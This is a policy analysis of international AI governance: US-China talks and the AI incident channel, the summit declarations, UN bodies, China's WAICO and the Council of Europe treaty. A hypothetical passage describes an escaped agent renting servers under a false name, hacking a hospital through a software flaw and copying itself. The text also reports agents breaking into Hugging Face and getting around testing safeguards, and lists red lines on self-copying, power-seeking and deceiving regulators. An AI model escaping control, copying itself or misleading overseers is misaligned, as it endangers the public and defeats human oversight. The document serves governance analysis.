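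Biological weapons are hard to control because germs are small and multiply, and because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Model weights and drone software are more like germs than uranium in that anyone with one copy can make more. Limits on training have a better precedent in nuclear controls, but only while dangerous models need large numbers of special chips. Once somebody has trained a model, controlling its spread looks more like controlling germs. The Soviet biological weapons programme also suggests that whistleblowers may not expose a violation quickly. Thousands of people knew about the programme, but the first to give the West a detailed account did so some fifteen years after it expanded.

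### Chinese and Russian views on inspections

Some Chinese scientists openly support verification. Andrew Yao and others met Western colleagues in Venice in September 2024 and called for research that would let states check one another's claims about AI safety. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, including the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, examined how the two countries could check commitments on AI. They argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders, and they also discuss its limits.

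Chinese officials have been warier when the monitoring is American. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" in its H20 chips, and cited calls in Congress for location tracking. A commentary from Fudan University warns that Washington may demand to monitor how buyers use exported chips for as long as the chips are in use. Even if Americans see a location check as verification, Chinese officials may see it as the off-switch that Putin fears. US officials already visit some Chinese buyers of controlled goods, but only with the consent of China's commerce ministry.

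Russia is not known to have proposed or accepted any inspection of its AI data centres, and its recent conduct in arms control is discouraging. It halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022. When Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, he called it absurd to expect Russia to admit American inspectors while the West was helping Ukraine to attack its bases. Yet Russia and China both say they want a binding verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001. Evidently neither country objects to inspections as such, but it is easier to support a system that the United States is expected to block.

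### Whether verification has to come first

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. Wagman wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

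Imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. In the earlier two-state example, a government with no fear of runaway AI gets 4 if both sides pace and 5 if it races alone. Suppose the other side would catch it cheating with probability *d*, and both would then race, which gives it 2. Cheating is worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, on average, so keeping the promise is better when *d* is above one-third. A one-in-three chance would be a low standard for inspectors, but they would have to catch the cheating state before it gained anything from its lead. If one secret run could give a state a decisive advantage, it might accept a much higher risk of discovery.

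The argument for starting with modest promises is that verification takes years of cooperation to build. For example, a 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Washington and Moscow said from 1976 that they would respect the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, partly because they could not measure the size of its explosions accurately from a distance. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure a test on its own territory, and two years later the treaty came into force with better checks. The early promise led to disputes, but it also set a limit that the two sides could later work out how to verify.

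Even Scher and colleagues, who want one of the strictest treaties proposed, describe a gradual start. The two governments would first make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification. Later they would exchange confidential lists of data centres and announce large training runs in advance. Limits would follow only after the governments had tested ways to check them.

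States can start at once with promises they would gain little by breaking, such as promises to share testing methods or to warn others about an escaped agent. A promise to stop training stronger models should wait until it can be checked, because a state that secretly broke it could get far ahead of one that kept it. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long such cheating can last when nobody has the right to inspect.

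## What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, such as an agent escaping. Warning each other this way requires no inspectors. The channel is the most practical of their agreements on AI, which began in 2024 and consist mostly of short passages in separate national texts.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

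The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Asia Society points out that the Chinese side was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not its arms control department. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Each side published its own summary, and they announced no commitments.

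No second round followed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because general diplomats and White House officials ran the channel and no institution with technical skill had a stake in continuing it after Trump took office. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

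In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this wording. The statement covers only nuclear weapons, and only the final decision to use them, so an AI system could still warn a president of incoming missiles or recommend a response. In July 2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

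### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. Most of the evidence for this came from China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who confirmed the agreement but gave no date, agenda or list of participants. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit was about deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Bessent had spoken publicly about talks to keep models away from nonstate actors, but by July the US government had issued no statement equivalent to China's.

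The talks began as an addition to trade negotiations. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York to discuss tariffs and other economic matters. They also discussed AI-related issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

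Bessent's account of the New York talks covered more than the misuse he had spoken of in May. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), the planned channel would include an emergency hotline, and the two sides hoped to reach a common view of major risks such as out-of-control agents. If the Chinese negotiators said the same in private, the two governments were now discussing loss of control.

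### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then described the result in separate texts. The texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely but not completely.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
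| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The American term could therefore suggest that the two governments had agreed to discuss machines more capable than people, but their texts would equally allow a meeting about chatbots or fraud.

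Neither text limits what a company may train, requires testing before release or sets up inspections. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

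At the same summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails for AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, Reuters recalled in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had accepted a way to report accidents but resisted rules that might prevent them. Three days after the summit, Guo said China was willing to continue the talks with Washington but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, Xinhua reported. Beijing can present the talks as a step towards global rules, and the White House as an alternative to them.

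### The agenda for November

Chinese negotiators had little time to settle details in September, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. One person involved told it that time had been so short that the two sides had left specific problems for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what they would have to settle:

- what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by a model amounts to serious loss of control
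- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens if a government fails to report

The list is more specific about loss of control than either official text. It also shows how little the governments had settled, because a channel for incidents can hardly work until both sides know what counts as an incident.

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". The channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported that he planned to make superintelligence a main subject of talks with Chinese officials during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the following week.

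It is unclear whether the dialogue took place as planned. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Caixin still described the next round as set for November. Neither government is known to have announced a session by early December. Bessent may have considered his conversations in Shenzhen to be the promised exchange. They would satisfy both September texts, which set no requirements for attendance or length.

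### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he expresses the agreement in three ways, each with a different scope:

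- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Suppose a general orders an attack across a river and sends 200 drones that choose their own targets. The first version might require a person to take part in every choice of target. Under the second, whether the attack is allowed depends on whether it is a major action in itself or only a small part of one. The third allows it because a person launched the operation. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and "involved" could include an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets without reading it.

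Any use of nuclear weapons would surely be major, so the understanding would include what Biden and Xi said in Lima. How much it adds to their statement depends on which version the leaders had in mind. The third version would hardly restrict the weapons that diplomats were discussing in Geneva that week.

No Chinese text confirms the military understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes to Xi the view that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, and neither does Xinhua's longer account in Chinese. Of the two, only the Chinese account reports that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

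Xi may have accepted the military point but not wanted to announce a limit on his army. Or he may have made a general remark about human control, which Bessent gave a more specific meaning. The Lima statement makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, because Beijing published the wording it accepted there. Until China publishes something similar, the understanding is one American official's account of a private conversation, which is weaker than a joint public statement.

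### Who has the authority and who has the expertise

Asia Society finds that, in both governments, the people who lead the talks are not those who know most about frontier models. It calls this the expertise-authority gap. The table shows who would matter most to the dialogue.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks | Treasury Department, under Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
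| Testing frontier models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other institutes |
| Knowledge of cyberattacks | National Security Agency (NSA) and others | Security ministries and the army |
| Power over a model | No clear owner; the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access | Cyberspace Administration, for public services |
| Direct access to the leader | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

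Bessent has Trump's confidence and already ran the trade negotiations, but the Treasury has little experience with AI and he has only a small staff. CAISI has the most testing experience and voluntary agreements with five leading developers, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations for a time, although it later published a joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3.

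Other American agencies know things they may not want to discuss with China. The NSA both defends computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, which makes it an awkward partner for a Chinese delegation. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in top-secret facilities since April 2024 to see whether they help people obtain nuclear or radiological weapons.

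China's commerce and foreign ministries can negotiate, but they cannot give orders to the army, the security services or the planning agency. The institutes that test models cannot give them orders either, and CnAISDA, the network many of these institutes belong to, does no testing itself. One likely participant, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. Cai Qi could connect these groups because he also sits on the Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. Cai, He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi all attended the Shenzhen meeting, but neither their attendance nor the published accounts show who will be responsible for AI.

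These gaps make even an exchange about testing difficult. Chinese researchers have argued they cannot properly assess a model without access to it, which people in Washington can easily take as a request for American technology. Asia Society suggests starting with models that could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, since neither government wants that knowledge to reach third parties. That may be the easiest subject, but it would return the dialogue to misuse. According to the analysis, even a modest set of arrangements would probably take one to two years, and only the most optimistic scenario includes loss of control.

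### If an agent escaped

Suppose an agent escapes from an American company during a test. It rents servers in Singapore under a false name, uses an unknown software flaw to break into a hospital network in Guangdong, and leaves copies of itself in both places. The company notices strange charges on an account and realises what has happened.

The channel would be of no use until the company told the US government. The September texts contain only commitments between governments and don't require developers to report anything. If the company investigated for two days before telling anyone, the US government could keep its commitment and still warn China too late.

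Someone in Washington would then have to call someone in Beijing. Bessent and He Lifeng, who negotiated the arrangement, are the obvious pair, but neither could explain how to recognise the agent on a hospital computer. Technical staff at CAISI, the company and the NSA could. Their natural counterparts in China would be at the national computer emergency response centre and the Cyberspace Administration. No public text names either group. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

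A useful warning would include the agent's abilities, the task it was trying to complete, the addresses it was using and a way to detect its copies. Beijing would also need to know about the software flaw, or the agent could return after the hospital had removed it. Washington might hesitate to disclose the flaw, because American intelligence agencies could be using it. The company might object to revealing that an unreleased model existed. The public texts do not require either of them to disclose any of this.

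The speed of a warning would matter a great deal, because if the number of infected computers doubled every six hours, one infected computer would become 16 after a day and 4,096 after three days. No published rule sets a deadline for governments to give warning.

China might also take the intrusion for an American attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao is deputy director, warns that a distrustful rival could easily see AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. An early call from Washington would help, since a government that had launched a secret attack would be unlikely to announce it. A call after the hospital had found the intruder would be less convincing, because a guilty government could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Washington might have to hand over logs from the company's test to be believed, and again no text requires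 it to.

The United States and China have not agreed on what either side could do next. American engineers might know how to disable the copies, but they would need China's permission to access computers in Guangdong. China might demand that the company switch off the original model everywhere. Singapore would have no right to a warning, because the channel covers only the United States and China.

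An escape involving a Chinese open-weight model would be even harder to fit into the scheme. If a company in Berlin altered Kimi K3.1 Pro and lost control of it, the developer, Moonshot, would be Chinese, the operator German and the victim perhaps American. Moonshot might not know the altered model existed. Neither September text says whether China would have to report the incident, or whether the channel covers only systems that run inside the two countries.

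### The case that these steps matter

The analysts CBS News cited saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. A hotline is useful even between governments that distrust each other, because both lose if one mistakes an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, though they agreed on little else. Xiao argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

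Each side also learns how the other works through regular meetings. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials expect the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weak points. But if Beijing thinks the talks are meant to collect intelligence, it will send people who know little. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about a rival's capabilities can also make developers less careful.

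The agenda has also moved closer to the issue of loss of control since the May summit. Bessent mentioned runaway agents in September, and his list for November included testing before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system. That could lead to matching domestic requirements, which each government could enforce on its own companies without a treaty.

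### The case that they are talk

Neither government has given anything up. All the agreements are public statements, the lowest of the four grades of evidence, and the one on military decisions is weaker evidence still because only one side has described it. A government with no fear of AI would also have accepted them, since they require almost nothing and improve relations with an important trading partner. Bessent himself said on 20 November that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions earlier that week.

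A channel is also of little use if the other side doesn't answer. The two countries already had a defence hotline in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing refused. China might respond differently to a warning about its own hospitals, but a government that feels accused may choose not to answer.

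The link with trade gives the AI talks powerful sponsors, but it is another weakness because a quarrel over tariffs could end them. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The Geneva talks ended with the administration they depended on, and the new talks depend heavily on two presidents who get on well and on a treasury secretary with many other duties.

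The sceptics are right about what the agreements prove, but the incident channel can be useful even if neither government fears runaway AI. A state that only wants to avoid an accidental war would still have reason to use it. The channel could also produce better evidence of concern than the texts that created it. If a government reported an escape that the other side would never have discovered, that would suggest concern, because the government would be accepting embarrassment, awkward questions about its laboratories and perhaps the loss of a secret.

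Trump and Xi could next settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time this year. The simplest improvements would be a shared definition of a serious incident, a deadline for reporting it and the names of two offices that can be reached at any hour. A joint text on military decisions would also show whether Xi agrees with Bessent's account.

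## Attempts at agreement among many states

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not cover the other countries where an escaped agent might find a server. A wider agreement could, and governments have tried to reach one at summits, at the United Nations and through new organisations. These attempts can be judged by who joined, whether the text names loss of control, whether it is binding, and whether anyone checks compliance. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is the only government text discussed below that names loss of control and that both the United States and China signed. It isn't binding, and nobody checks whether the signers follow it.

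### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. They wrote that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In a passage that MIRI quotes, they also wrote that many of the risks are international and best addressed through cooperation. They left each country to decide what to do.

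Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific, describing systems that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission. They also agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement.

At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, discussions of risk were, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, "not so much deprioritised as excised". In hotels around the city, researchers and companies presented their work on security threats, while speakers at the summit told delegates that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* notes that the final declaration contains nothing concrete about AI risks. The declaration does not mention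 the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

China and India were among the 58 countries that signed the Paris summit's statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) reported that Britain said the statement did not go far enough on national security.

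More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. They included the United States, which had not signed the previous summit's declaration. The New Delhi declaration dealt with access to AI, skills, energy use and economic growth, and relied on voluntary measures.

| Summit | What governments wrote about loss of control | United States | China | India | Russia |
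|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Problems of control could bring substantial risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| Seoul, 2024 | Systems might deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | Nothing specific | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nothing specific | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes |

The number of signers roughly tripled while the passages on loss of control disappeared. Part of the growth came from longer guest lists, since Britain had invited only selected countries, while France and India wanted broad meetings. But the American signature in New Delhi is hard to explain except by the text's content. The same administration had refused to sign a vague text in Paris a year earlier, but signed one in New Delhi that contained no demands on American companies.

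### The calls of late 2026

Governments took up the subject again, outside the summit series, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 21 September, Norway and Finland led a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which describes a partial loss of control, though they did not use that term.

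The signers want companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability levels. No other government text in this section comes as close to the kind of checks described earlier. But the United States, China, Russia, India, France, Britain, Japan and South Korea did not sign, and most of the signers have no frontier developer for such an institution to inspect.

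Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it that day, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

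The list of signers has since changed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added, and nine companies, with the Japanese company Sakana AI removed. Ziegler reported that Japan's prime minister had not signed, so the Dutch list may have confused the company with the country. The call remains open to new endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

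The French and Canadian versions also differ in wording. In the French text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", while the Canadian version leaves out verification.

The Paris Call explicitly names loss of control and misalignment. Its most useful provision commits developers to building fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and when only the company uses it. China's Interim Measures do not cover internal use, and Japan's bill apparently does not either.

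However, the promise covers only operations "within their control", so, like the one-click control in China's framework, it does not cover escaped copies or open-weight models that other people run. The signers acknowledge the related problem of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they promise only to recognise the importance of addressing it.

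Other promises depend on conditions that each signer can interpret for itself. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires little in a country without such standards. The signers recognise the value of sharing information about incidents quickly and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

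The Paris Call counts as a public statement under the test of costly signals. It is somewhat better evidence about the companies than about the governments, because the companies would have to do most of the work and journalists can now ask them about their shutdown mechanisms. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States, China, Russia and India all belong to the G20, so they would at least have to respond to the proposal.

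### Resolutions and experts at the United Nations

Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

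Both resolutions apply only outside the military field, and neither singles out loss of control. The American text asks states to promote safeguards throughout an AI system's life. The Chinese one is mainly about training, infrastructure and equal access. The two rivals supported each other's texts, which was a modest diplomatic success, but it was easy because neither text would have changed what laboratories in either country were allowed to do.

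The UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write yearly reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. These reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Governments, companies and researchers discuss the panel's findings at the Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

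Neither body can make rules or inspect companies, and their mandates exclude military AI. They could still help states reach a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and states signed a climate convention two years later. But the United States supported the climate panel at the time, and it voted against appointing the AI panel. Unlike climate scientists, who can measure the atmosphere themselves, the AI panel's experts cannot test an unreleased model without its developer's permission, so they depend on what developers choose to tell them.

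American policy had changed by then. In September 2025, eighteen months after the American resolution, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This objection applies to almost any UN body with real powers, including the institution that the 20 countries proposed a year later.

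The Security Council is the only United Nations body that could impose a binding duty on every member. It discussed AI on 23 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors on the risks, according to ABC News. They included the heads of both the company whose agents had carried out the July break-in and the company they had broken into. The meeting is not known to have produced a resolution. The United States, China and Russia can each veto one. When the Council first discussed AI in 2023, Russia's delegate questioned whether the subject belonged there.

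On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't require countries to negotiate one. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the deadline. The early reactions of the US and Chinese governments to that decision will probably matter more than the number of smaller states that support it.

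### China's world AI organisation

China presents itself as the main supporter of global rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed discussions within the UN framework on "an international institution to govern AI", as MIRI records. It also stressed national sovereignty and equal rights for countries of all sizes. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China called for shared methods of testing for risk, exchanges of information about threats between countries and an emergency response, but also for open source, common technical standards and help for developing countries.

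Premier Li Qiang announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day as the action plan. He warned delegates, many from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech on loss of control. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to Putin, signed for Russia, and Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

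Eight more countries soon joined, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 members. It counts 16 in Asia, including Russia, and 13 in Africa. Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Pakistan and South Africa are members, but India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and all European Union countries are not. Three members, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also signed the Norwegian and Finnish call two months later, so some governments see no need to choose between the two approaches.

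A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit observers. WAICO's three priorities are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, and supporting the UN's work. The founding agreement refers to developing AI in a safe direction, but loss of control is not among the priorities.

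A Chinese research institute describes a broader role for WAICO, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. In this role, WAICO would coordinate how countries classify the risks of large models and respond jointly to AI attacks across borders. The institute also lists subjects on which China and the United States could still work together. Its examples of extreme danger are lethal autonomous weapons and models that help make biological weapons. The second is a case of misuse, and neither involves a general-purpose system that escapes its developer's control.

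WAICO is still being set up. In November 2026, China became the first country to ratify the agreement creating it, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported. On 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said WAICO had 38 founding members and would concentrate on practical cooperation with the Global South, according to Xinhua. WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC described it.

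Ratification legally obliges China to support WAICO, but so far the agreement does not require it to restrain Moonshot or Alibaba. WAICO has no known power to inspect a laboratory, require a test or delay a release. China is also its only member with a frontier developer, so a limit on frontier models agreed within WAICO would apply almost entirely to Chinese companies, and China has not proposed one. SESEC asks whether the organisation will allow real variety or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards, and compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

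In 2023 China proposed discussing an institution within the UN framework, but WAICO is independent of the United Nations and has its headquarters in Shanghai. Beijing can argue that the United States would have obstructed a UN body. WAICO could still help with loss of control, because its Council could set up a working group to pass on warnings of escaped agents. Many of its members have few specialists who could detect such an agent, and the channel between Washington and Beijing includes no commitments to them.

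### BRICS and Russia

Russia has joined WAICO, but it has promoted its own ideas on AI mainly through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. BRICS leaders issued their fullest statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for global rules centred on the United Nations, respect for each country's digital sovereignty, wider access to technology and protection against unauthorised use of data to train AI. They did not make loss of control a priority, and the statement created no duties.

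In December 2024, while Russia chaired BRICS, Putin announced an AI alliance network at Sber's AI Journey conference. It would connect national AI associations and development institutions in BRICS and other interested countries so they could do joint research and gain access to one another's markets. Because Russia is under sanctions, such partners are useful to it regardless of its views on runaway AI.

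The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, has taken a similar position. Its leaders called for safe and responsible AI "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty" and for a balance between development and security, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They also asked the organisation's banks to help finance AI projects.

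These statements suit Russia because they define the problem as unequal access and foreign domination. They would not give inspectors access to a Russian data centre. If every state decides for itself what safety requires, a government that allowed a dangerous experiment would not have broken any rule it had agreed to. The emphasis on sovereignty also makes BRICS unlikely to set up verification, although India, Brazil and South Africa might accept more scrutiny than Russia would.

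### The Council of Europe's treaty

One AI agreement, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, is a treaty that places duties on governments. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed immediately, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*. Countries outside Europe can join, and Japan and Canada signed later. China and India have not signed, and Russia left the Council in 2022 after its invasion of Ukraine.

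The convention mainly protects people affected by AI from violations of their rights, such as discrimination by a system that decides who gets welfare payments. Governments that ratify it must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether to ban some uses. They report to one another on how they apply it, and each must have a domestic body to oversee compliance. Reporting is a weaker check than inspection, but most of the other texts provide less.

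Three exemptions in the convention exclude most of what would matter for loss of control. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

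If an intelligence agency trained an agent to break into foreign networks and the agent escaped, the government could treat the whole project as a matter of national security under the convention. If a private laboratory lost control of an unreleased model, its government could argue that the model was still under development, although an experiment that ran on outsiders' computers would be harder to excuse. Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's specific duties to private companies or use other suitable measures.

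The exemptions made the treaty acceptable to states with large armies and intelligence services. The Biden administration signed it, but probably would not have done so without them. The Trump administration is not known to have asked the Senate to approve it.

### Scientists and red lines

The most precise international statements on loss of control have come from scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and bring together senior researchers from China and the West, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed that no AI system should cross any of five red lines:

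- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval
- taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- greatly helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

A red line of this kind is easier to negotiate than a general promise of safety, because two governments can ask whether a model copied itself without agreeing on what "safe" means. The wording still leaves room for dispute, since a regulator would need to decide what counts as undue power or serious harm. The scientists therefore called for ways to measure how close a model is to each line, and later for research on verification.

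The proposal had some influence on official language. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul wrote about systems that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes a passage on self-copying AI, appeared six months after the meeting, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing framework later set its own red lines. But scientists had discussed these dangers for years, and British officials had their own advisers, so the timing alone does not prove that the dialogues caused the changes. An effect is more likely in Beijing than in most capitals because Xue is on a Chinese government committee.

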